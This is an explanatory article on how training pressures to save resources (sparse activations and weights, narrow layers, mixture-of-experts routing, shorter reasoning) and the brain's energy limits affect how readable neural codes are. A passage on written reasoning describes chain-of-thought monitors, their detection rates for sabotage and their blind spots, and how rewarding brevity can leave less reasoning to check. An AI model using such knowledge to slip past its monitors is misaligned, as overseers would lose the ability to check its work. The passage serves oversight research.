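# How efficiency pressures in training affect whether models stay interpretable

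## What are efficiency pressures, and what makes a model interpretable?

An efficiency pressure is anything in training that rewards a neural network for using less of some resource, such as neurons, activity, connections or words of written reasoning. Interpretability is the effort to find out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it. Changing what training rewards can therefore change how the network stores information, and so how much of that information people can interpret.

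*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard: understanding a network's mechanisms should let a person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The paper concedes that the field is far from most of its goals. In practice, researchers measure narrower things, such as whether a neuron has a single meaning. Here, "auditor" means anyone who tries to understand a network, from an academic with one small model to a safety team checking a product before release.

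### How a transformer works

Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and carries that list, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something about a noun several words back. A feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the stream instead of replacing it:

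$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, the model turns the final list into its prediction of what comes next, a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

These neurons are in the feed-forward networks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. A neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function that roughly keeps positive values and flattens negative ones. The result is the neuron's activation. Other weights determine what an active neuron adds back to the stream. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue for starting with neurons because the function acts on each one separately, which makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. This argument doesn't apply to single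 entries of the residual stream, because one could rotate all the stream's directions, adjust the weights to match and have essentially the same model.

Training means adjusting a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The training software works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over a very large body of text. Because the loss depends only on these probabilities, the procedure doesn't reward a network for being easy to understand.

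### What training can charge for

Developers can make a model economise by building in a hard limit, or by adding an auxiliary loss, a term on top of the main task:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{amount of the resource used}$$

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The blogger hisku points out in *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* that a model can exceed a soft limit, unlike a hard one, wherever the gain on the task outweighs the penalty.

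| Resource | How developers charge for it | Does the charge save computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Width and parameter count | Build the network with fewer neurons or a narrower residual stream | Yes |
| Activity | Penalise activations, or keep only the largest few | Usually not, since ordinary hardware multiplies by the zeros anyway |
| Connections | Penalise weights, or force most of them to zero | Rarely, when the zeros are scattered |
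| Experts per token | Send each token to a few of many small networks | Yes |
| Tokens of reasoning | Give a higher reward for a shorter chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers | Yes |

Penalties on activations and weights usually take one of three forms. Suppose three weights, or three activations, have the values 3, 0 and −4.

- The L0 penalty counts the nonzero values, so it charges 2.
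- The L1 penalty adds up their sizes and ignores the signs, so it charges 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 penalty adds up their squares, so it charges 9 + 0 + 16 = 25.

If the values are instead 5, 0 and 0, the L0 penalty falls to 1 and the L1 penalty to 5, but the L2 penalty stays at 25. Shrinking a value from 0.1 to zero reduces the L1 penalty by 0.1 but the L2 penalty by only 0.01, so L1 tends to produce exact zeros, while L2 tends to leave many small values. L0 measures sparsity most directly but is the hardest to train with, because the count does not change when a weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 and so does not indicate which way to adjust the weight. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid this problem by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. Their models have weight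 sparsity, meaning that most connection strengths are exactly zero. This differs from activation sparsity, in which few neurons are active on any one input, however many connections each has.

In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, yet these models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that multiply these blocks manage about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for everything else. Restricting connections in this way therefore doesn't save computation, so developers will do it only if they want its side effects. Sending each token to a few experts does save money, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and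 Lee, 2026) describes that design as the dominant choice for scaling language models. Any effect that expert routing has on interpretability is therefore already present in widely used systems.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of its feed-forward networks with a set of $N$ smaller ones, the experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for the token at hand. The layer runs only the few experts the router selects, often those with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

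$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input from the residual stream, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert not selected. If a router with eight experts selects the second and the seventh with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is $0.7\,E_2(x) + 0.3\,E_7(x)$, and the layer does not run the other six experts on that token. Each expert has its own neurons, so an auditor can study the neurons or treat the whole expert as one unit.

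Routing sparsity is the share of experts active per token, so a lower value means sparser routing. It is 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, both open-weight models.

### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". Gurnee and colleagues add that most people should be able to recognise the property, and acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition. A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. In language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seems to respond to French text and little else, and another that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated fragments.

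One likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This causes errors, called interference, when overlapping features are active together. Analyzing larger components instead of neurons does not easily avoid this problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations may span several layers.

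A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a bracket. Gao and colleagues treat it as a graph whose nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The simplest feed-forward circuit, in which one neuron reads one entry and writes to one entry, has three nodes and two edges.

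### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie in overlapping directions, an auditor can try to recover the directions after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder takes the activations $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$, zero or positive, for each dictionary entry. A decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, with a constant $b$, to give an approximation $\hat{x}$:

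$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first part of the loss increases as the copy gets worse. The second part is an L1 penalty on the strengths. It includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

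To see what the L1 penalty does, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Adding three units of the first direction to four of the second reproduces the activations exactly, with a penalty of 7. Five units of the third direction do the same with a penalty of 5, so training favours the description that uses one feature. This dictionary has three directions in a two-dimensional space, and in the same way a dictionary can hold more features than the model has neurons.

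In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. But about 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the team says it lacks rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

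Later reviews also describe limits of sparse autoencoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features or merge related concepts into one feature, and that it mainly shows what a model represents at one point, not how later layers transform it. Failing to find a clean feature is weak evidence that the model lacks one, since the search may have used the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

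The L1 penalty here applies to the sparse autoencoder, a second network used to interpret the model, and does not change the model itself. Efficiency pressures, by contrast, act on the model being interpreted.

### Four things an auditor can read

**Single neurons.** The usual measure is k-sparse probing, which tests how well a concept can be predicted from only k neurons. The auditor collects text with and without the concept, picks the k neurons whose average activation differs most between the two sets, and trains a simple classifier on those neurons alone. The score is usually F1, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

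$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A high score at k = 1 suggests that the model has a neuron for the concept, but not that the neuron responds only to that concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, yet such titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. A low score can also mislead. A larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online, so a one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would do worse even though each neuron was more specific. Probing also gives little evidence about whether the model *uses* the neuron.

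**Circuit size** is the number of edges in the smallest circuit sufficient for a task. For each of 20 small tasks in Python code, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task to a fixed standard with every other node frozen at its average activation. They then counted the edges. Fewer edges mean less to trace, but the count doesn't measure whether a person can say what any node stands for, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea of interpretability. The count also depends on the tasks chosen, and an auditor can't learn from a small circuit for closing quotation marks how the model handles a request to deceive someone.

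**Experts.** Herbst and colleagues gave a language model the 20 text passages in which an expert contributed most strongly to the residual stream, and had it describe the expert's role in one sentence. A separate language model then judged which of 20 held-out passages fitted the description. The expert was active in ten of them, and other experts were active in the other ten. If the model accepts nine of the first ten and one of the second ten, the F1 score is 0.9. Herbst and colleagues say that a high score shows that a label is descriptive but does not prove that the expert has a causal effect on the output, which they tested separately. Because the description is based on the expert's strongest contributions, it may also miss what the expert does routinely.

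**Written reasoning.** Unlike the other three, this method has the auditor read text the model has produced rather than examine its internals. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is now commonly another language model, which reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The simplest measure is the detection rate: if testers know of 100 runs that contain sabotage and the monitor flags 80, the rate is 80%. It has to be read alongside the rate of false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every run would have a detection rate of 100%. Testers also need to know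 which runs were bad to calculate it. They often have to rely on rules of thumb, and the resulting labelling errors make the estimates less reliable, according to a LessWrong post on evaluating chain of thought monitorability. A detection rate also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to test for.

A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Penalizing reasoning tokens need not make neurons easier or harder to interpret, so a mixture-of-experts model trained to be brief could in principle have very readable neurons and very little written reasoning to check. The measures can also diverge within a single family of models. Gao and colleagues found that making weights sparser shrank the circuits. They also tried replacing each node's activation with one of two values, roughly "on" and "off", to see whether its exact strength mattered. With total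 parameters held constant, this generally worked less well in the sparser models, though the results were noisy. An auditor of the sparser models would have fewer connections to trace but more to explain about how strongly each node was active.

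## What does a limited energy supply do to the brain's code?

Neuroscientists studied efficiency pressures long before anyone trained a language model, because a brain has to run on little energy. The human brain makes up less than 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its calories, and the cortex, its folded outer layer, uses half of that, according to *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022). The pressure is to limit neural activity and the connections that carry it. Experimenters record single neurons and try to work out what each one represents. Some of the theory predicts that saving energy makes neurons easier to interpret, but only under conditions that brains and artificial networks often don't meet.

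### What spikes and synapses cost

A neuron signals by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along its output fibre to synapses, the junctions where it influences other neurons. Signalling lets charged particles flow across the cell's membrane, and the cell then uses ATP, the molecule that powers most of its work, to pump them back. Lennie (2003) estimated the net energy use of one spike at about 2.4 billion ATP molecules. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* draws on that work and on Attwell and Laughlin (2001) to estimate that signalling takes 52% of the energy the neocortex uses. Spikes use so much energy that a population of neurons can't keep firing at a high rate for long. In the blowfly's retina, sending one bit of information across one synapse takes more than 100,000 ATP molecules, a figure that Schreiber (2002) takes from measurements by Laughlin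 and colleagues.

Both early energy budgets attributed more energy use to spikes than to synapses, but later work reversed the order. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* attributes the likely error to an assumption that synapses release their chemical signal less often than they do. A newer rodent budget, reported in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, assigns about 20% of grey matter's non-housekeeping energy use to spikes and 50% to their effects in the receiving neurons. In this budget, the spike itself uses only about 0.12 billion ATP molecules. A theory that penalises only firing rates therefore leaves out the largest energy use. A brain can save energy by firing less or by weakening its synapses, and these may change the code differently.

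### Less redundancy and fewer active neurons

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that neurons represent the information an animal needs using as few resources as possible. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, trace it to Attneave (1954) and Barlow (1961). Barlow proposed that neurons should reduce redundancy, the part of one neuron's message that could be predicted from the others. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so two neurons that each signal the brightness of one point carry mostly the same information. If one neuron instead signals the brightness of one point and the other signals the difference between the points, the second can stay nearly silent most of the time. In 1969 Barlow used the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of processing to use fewer spikes to carry an equivalent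 message.

Olshausen and Field (1996) turned a related idea into a training objective. Their model describes a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns. It is trained with the same kind of loss as a sparse autoencoder, so only a few patterns are active for any one patch. Here, though, the penalised code is itself the model of the brain. On natural images, the learned patterns were small striped patches, each with its own position and orientation, much like the stimuli that drive many neurons in the visual cortex. The efficient code is also easy to describe in this case. However, *Convex Efficient Coding* notes that nobody knows under what conditions sparse coding produces such patterns, so the result gives little guidance about other data.

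Efficiency can also split one variable between two neurons. In the retina, an "ON" neuron fires when a quantity rises above its middle value and an "OFF" neuron fires when it falls below, so each covers only half the range. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that this split saves energy when the variable is usually away from its resting value, but not when it is sparse (usually at rest). An experimenter who expects one neuron per variable would find two in the first case, though each would still be easy to interpret.

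### How often should a neuron fire?

Levy and Baxter (1996) accounted for the energy that spikes use, which redundancy reduction alone leaves out. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, they showed that the codes able to represent the most are generally not the best ones once energy use is considered.

The argument is simplest for a neuron that either fires or stays silent in each short interval. Suppose that it fires with probability $p$, independently from one interval to the next, that an interval of rest costs 1 unit of energy, and that an interval with a spike costs $r$ units. The information $H$ per interval, in bits, and the average energy $E$ are then

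$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad E(p) = (1-p)+rp = 1+(r-1)p$$

Information alone is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where the neuron is least predictable. The aim here is to maximise $H/E$, the information per unit of energy. At the maximum, the derivative of this ratio is zero, which means that $H'E = HE'$. Since $H'(p) = \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$ and $E'(p) = r-1$, this gives

$$\bigl(1+(r-1)p\bigr)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p} = (r-1)\bigl(-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr)$$

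The term $-(r-1)\,p\log_2 p$ is on both sides and cancels. Collecting what remains gives

$$\log_2 p = r\log_2(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = (1-p)^r$$

The equation has no simple closed solution for most values of $r$, but a computer can solve it quickly.

| Cost of a spike, $r$ | Best firing probability, $p$ | Bits per interval | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy at $p = 0.5$ |
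|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | about 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

The saving requires more neurons. At $r = 10$, about 155 neurons firing at the most energy-efficient rate carry as much information as 100 neurons that fire half the time, but use 30% less energy. Pressure to save energy on spikes therefore leads to larger populations with less activity in each neuron, as long as idle neurons use little energy.

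How sparse the brain's code should be depends on the real value of $r$, and estimates differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, calculated that signalling adds 1.3 to 2.1 times the energy a neuron uses at rest, which corresponds to $r$ between 2.3 and 3.1 here, and that the best share of active neurons is between 30% and 40%. They included the upkeep of ten glial cells, which support neurons but don't fire, in each neuron's energy use. With one glial cell per neuron, the same figures would put $r$ between about 6 and 7 and the best share near 20%.

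Recorded firing rates don't settle the matter, because the comparison depends on the interval length. *Energetic Constraints* gives average rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second. With 10-millisecond intervals, $p = 0.033$ means 3.3 spikes a second, which is within that range, but with 5-millisecond intervals it means 6.6, which is not. The model also leaves out noise. *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints* derives a family of optimal responses for a single neuron, which vary with the energy budget and the kind of noise. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) explain that for neurons that send graded messages through their spike counts, the optimum without noise at a fixed average is an exponential distribution. In this distribution, silence is the most common outcome and each higher count is rarer than the one below.

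None of this determines what a neuron stands for. A neuron that fires in 3% of intervals might respond to one thing present 3% of the time, or to three unrelated things each present 1% of the time. It would use the same amount of energy and carry information at the same rate in both cases.

### When one neuron per factor is cheapest

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) found conditions under which energy does determine what each neuron stands for. Factors are properties of a situation that vary separately, such as where an animal is and how far it is from an object. A code is disentangled if each neuron varies with at most one factor, though several neurons may share a factor.

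In their theorem, $k$ independent factors $e_1,\dots,e_k$ each have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and range from $-a$ to $a$. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline:

$$z_j = \sum_k M_{jk}e_k + b_j$$

The theorem adds two constraints. Activity can't be negative, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and the variances of all the neurons must add up to a fixed amount $C$, because otherwise the code with the least energy would have no activity at all. Energy is the average of the sum of squared activities, which is an L2 penalty. Under these conditions, every code with the least energy is disentangled.

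The proof turns on the baseline. A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean, and its mean is $b_j$, because the factors average zero. The baseline has to be high enough to keep activity from going below zero at the worst combination of factors. When the factors are independent, they can all take their worst values together, so the smallest allowed baseline is $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. Squaring this sum produces a cross term for each pair of factors that a neuron mixes, and the total energy is

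$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2=\Bigl(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)C+a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\ne l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The constraints fix the first part. The second part is zero only if no neuron gives weight to more than one factor.

Take two independent factors, each uniform on $[-1, 1]$, so that each has variance 1/3. In the code with one neuron per factor, the activities are $e_1 + 1$ and $e_2 + 1$. Each neuron has variance 1/3 and mean 1, so it costs $1/3 + 1 = 4/3$, and the pair costs 8/3. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

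$$z_1 = \frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2, \qquad z_2 = \frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2$$

The variances are still 1/3, but each baseline has to rise to $\sqrt2$. Each neuron's energy use is $1/3 + 2 = 7/3$, and the pair's is 14/3. The two codes carry the same information, and anyone who knows the rotation can undo it. An experimenter who records only $z_1$ is much worse off with the rotated code, because $z_1 = \sqrt2$ could mean that both factors are 0, or that one is 1 and the other is −1.

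If activity could be negative, neither code would need a baseline and both would have an L2 penalty of 2/3. Rotation alone doesn't change the L2 penalty, so the single-factor code has a lower penalty only because activity can't be negative. Many artificial networks have a similar constraint, because their neurons use a function, the ReLU, that replaces negative values with zero.

A second theorem extends the result to a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and has to reproduce them. It requires that the mixing preserve the angles between factors and their relative sizes, and that the weights reading out the code have a fixed total size. Jacob Zavatone-Veth noticed that the published version was wrong because it did not require the code to be linear, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Whittington and colleagues have since added this requirement and given a counterexample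 to the original version. The counterexample applies the retina's ON-OFF scheme to the rotated quantities $u = (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. One neuron carries $u$ when it is positive, another carries $-u$ when $u$ is negative, and two more do the same for $v$, so no baseline is needed. All four neurons mix both factors, yet the code uses 2/3 units of energy, half as much as the best linear code under the same limits.

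An ON-OFF code for $e_1$ and $e_2$ themselves also has an energy use of 2/3. When neurons can split a quantity this way, the energy penalty no longer distinguishes the code an experimenter could read from the rotated one. ReLU networks can form both kinds of code, so for them the argument depends on experiments.

### Tests in trained networks

Whittington and colleagues trained networks with L2 penalties on activity and on weights, and kept activity nonnegative with a ReLU or a further penalty. The weight penalty stops a network from shrinking its activity and enlarging its weights to compensate. They scored each neuron by dividing its information about the factor it tracks best by the sum of its information about every factor.

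In the simplest test, a linear network with one hidden layer received a mixture of six independent factors and had to produce another mixture of them. With all the constraints in place, separate groups of neurons represented separate factors. When the researchers removed any one constraint, individual neurons represented mixtures of factors.

The next networks had five hidden layers of ReLU neurons, and every layer became disentangled on the same kind of data. When the researchers cubed the inputs, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. The researchers conjecture that a layer can separate factors only once its activity is linearly related to them. If so, whether an experimenter finds separated factors depends on the layer as well as on the energy penalty.

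The constraints also worked in autoencoders, which compress data and rebuild it, including ones that had to untangle a nonlinear mixture. On a standard benchmark of synthetic images with six known factors, a constrained network separated the factors about as well as methods designed for the task, and often better. In all of these tests, the researchers had a complete list of the factors, which nobody has for ordinary text or for most of what the cortex does.

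The form of the penalty also matters. In the six-factor test, an L1 penalty on activity did not disentangle the neurons, and the two-factor example may show why. If activity can be negative, the average L1 penalty in that example is 1 for the code with one neuron per factor but about 0.94 for the mixed code, which is rotated by 45 degrees. The L1 penalty did separate six categories when only one was present at a time, so it seems to suit features that are usually absent. Most features of a text are usually absent, so the six-factor result doesn't apply directly to activity penalties in language models.

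### When factors don't vary independently

The theorem assumes that factors are independent, but real factors rarely are. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that modularity doesn't require full independence. It depends largely on whether the extreme values of one factor can occur together with the extreme values of another.

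The baseline again explains it. Suppose that two factors are uncorrelated, average zero and range from −1 to 1. Two single-factor neurons need baselines of 1 each. A neuron that adds the factors up needs a baseline $b$ large enough to cover the lowest sum that ever occurs, and mixing saves energy when

$$b^2 < 1^2 + 1^2$$

If both factors can be −1 at once, $b$ is 2 and $b^2$ is 4, so mixing the factors uses more energy than keeping them separate. If their lowest sum is instead −1.2, $b^2$ is 1.44 and mixing uses less. Whether mixing saves energy therefore depends on whether the data reach the corners of a plot of one factor against the other.

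The exact condition also depends on the correlations between factors, and a single observation can determine whether it is met. When Dorrell and colleagues removed one corner point from a dataset, the best code switched from single-factor neurons to mixed ones. This sensitivity comes from assuming that the code must reproduce every observation perfectly. When they let the code give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very rare observations.

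The same pattern held in networks that the theorem doesn't cover. In one test, a nonlinear network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When every combination of region and position was included, each hidden neuron tracked one of the two answers. Removing combinations at the corners made individual neurons track both. Removing combinations in the middle, or making the answers correlated while keeping all the corners, caused much less mixing. Dorrell and colleagues found similar results in networks trained on realistic images and in recurrent networks, which carry information forward in time.

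This may explain why two studies of grid cells disagreed. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any point of a regular hexagonal lattice. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the lattice warps towards places where the animal gets rewards, so the cells carry information about both position and reward. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotate the lattice but leave it a pure code for position. Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed during a day, which ruled out many combinations of position and reward. In Butler's experiment the two were correlated, but every combination could occur. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a mixture of rooms with fixed rewards and rooms with random ones. The networks kept position and reward in separate neurons unless every room had fixed rewards. The explanation fits both experiments,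 but it came after them. A stronger test would deliberately vary the combinations in living animals.

This matters to auditors because the readability of a network's neurons may depend on which combinations its training data leave out, even if the efficiency pressure stays the same.

### Mixed neurons and hungry mice

Many neurons in the cortex respond to several variables at once. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) described such neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) found neurons in the entorhinal cortex tuned to combinations of position, heading and speed. Some of this mixing helps with computation. Suppose an animal should go left for red squares and green circles, and right for red circles and green squares. No weighted sum of a "red" neuron and a "square" neuron gives the answer. If some neurons respond only to particular combinations, such as red squares,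 a weighted sum of their responses is enough. A code with more mixed neurons can therefore reduce the computation needed at later stages, and a theory that counts only the energy used by one population leaves out this benefit.

Some neurons may look mixed only because researchers haven't measured the variable those neurons follow. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and each neuron in the trained network followed a single object. When they analysed the network as if they knew of only two of the objects, the neurons that followed the third seemed to respond to both of the others. They don't think this explains all the evidence for mixed neurons. For instance, neurons tuned to both position and velocity seem to help update an animal's sense of where it is.

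Padamsey and colleagues tested how the cortex responds to an energy shortage. They restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until the animals were 15% lighter, and then let them eat their fill before recording so that immediate hunger would not affect the results. Neurons in the primary visual cortex used 29% less energy on excitatory synaptic currents than in well-fed mice, but fired just as often.

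The neurons kept up their firing because a given current now moved their voltage further and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level that triggers a spike. These changes also let random fluctuations set off more spikes in response to weak stimuli. Neurons in this area respond most to edges at a particular angle, and the range of angles that made them fire became 32% wider. A decoder using the population's activity could tell an outdoor scene from the home cage as well as before, but it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place. In a swimming task, the underfed mice did significantly worse than the others when two striped patterns differed by 7.5 degrees, but not when they differed by 10 or 5. Ten days of leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, restored the neurons' precision.

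The neurons saved energy at their synapses rather than by spiking less, so a theory based on firing rates would not have predicted the saving. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* presents a model in which weaker synapses are a sensible response to scarce energy. A neuron that preferred vertical edges still did, but its firing gave an experimenter weaker evidence that a vertical edge was there. An energy shortage can therefore make a code harder to read without making each neuron respond to a greater mix of features.

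The effect was weaker in female mice. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated the experiment with females that lost the same share of their weight as males. The females' neurons became 13% less selective for angle, compared with 27% in males, and energy use in their visual cortex fell by 12%, compared with 24%. Neither change in the females was statistically significant, though a smaller effect is still possible. Leptin also fell much less in females. A few weeks of scarcity in an adult animal also differ from a pressure that acts throughout evolution or training, when the whole code can reorganise.

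### Why an efficient code can be hard to read

There is still a serious case for reading single neurons. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that nonnegative firing and a limited energy budget often tie a neuron's responses to how the network solves its task. In one example, a small network can sort four points either by using a gap between the two classes or by treating each point separately. The size of the gap determines which method uses less energy, and researchers can tell which one the network has learned by looking at its hidden neurons. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that the general thesis is far from proven, especially in areas such as vision, where researchers often can't say exactly what the task is.

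*Convex Efficient Coding* gives a mathematical argument that if activity can't be negative and the neurons' responses differ enough from one another, every optimal code with the same overall pattern of similarities contains the same single-neuron responses. In that case, the responses experimenters find in single neurons aren't just the result of an arbitrary rotation of the code. But a uniquely determined response can still mix several variables.

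A deeper difficulty is that an energy limit does not require the code to be easy for an observer to interpret. Suppose that a population of neurons has to encode which of 100 equally common objects is present, and that, as before, a neuron at rest uses 1 unit of energy and a spike uses $r$. The population could have 100 neurons, one for each object, or it could have 15 neurons and signal each object with a different pair, since 15 neurons form 105 pairs.

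| Code | Cost at $r = 10$ | Cost at $r = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per object | 99 + 10 = 109 | 99 + 100 = 199 |
| One pair of neurons per object | 13 + 20 = 33 | 13 + 200 = 213 |

When each spike uses a great deal of energy, the readable code, with one neuron per category, uses less energy than the pair code. At the lower energy per spike, maintaining 100 mostly idle neurons uses more energy than the readable code saves on spikes, and the pair code needs less than a third as much energy in total. Whittington and colleagues prove that one neuron per category is best when idle neurons use no energy and the readout weights have a fixed total size. The best code therefore depends on what the budget includes.

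In the pair code, each neuron fires for about 13 objects. If those 13 were all animals, an experimenter could still give the neuron a sensible label. But the code uses the same amount of energy no matter which pair of neurons represents each object, so a neuron that fires for a spoon, a cloud and a horse uses no more energy than one that fires only for animals.

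## Does a shortage of neurons make features share them?

The 15-neuron pair code works because only one of the 100 objects is present at a time. But a sentence can be in French, inside quotation marks and about music at once, so features that share neurons can interfere with one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to show when the benefits of sharing outweigh this interference. The efficiency pressure here is a limit on width, the number of neurons or dimensions in a layer. The auditor tries to read single neurons, or the directions that represent single features.

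### A network with too few dimensions

The network receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ measures how far $h$ points along each of these directions, and the bias $b$ shifts each result up or down before it reaches the ReLU. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance $I_i$ of its feature:

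$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more than $m$ features. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks, in which the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second sum measures interference, which grows as the features' directions overlap. The ReLU removes some of this interference. When only one feature is active, the network computes a negative value for a feature pointing the opposite way, and the ReLU turns that value into zero, the correct value. A negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive errors too. Most of the remaining interference comes from features being active together, which seldom happens if each is rare.

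Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

### Two features, one neuron

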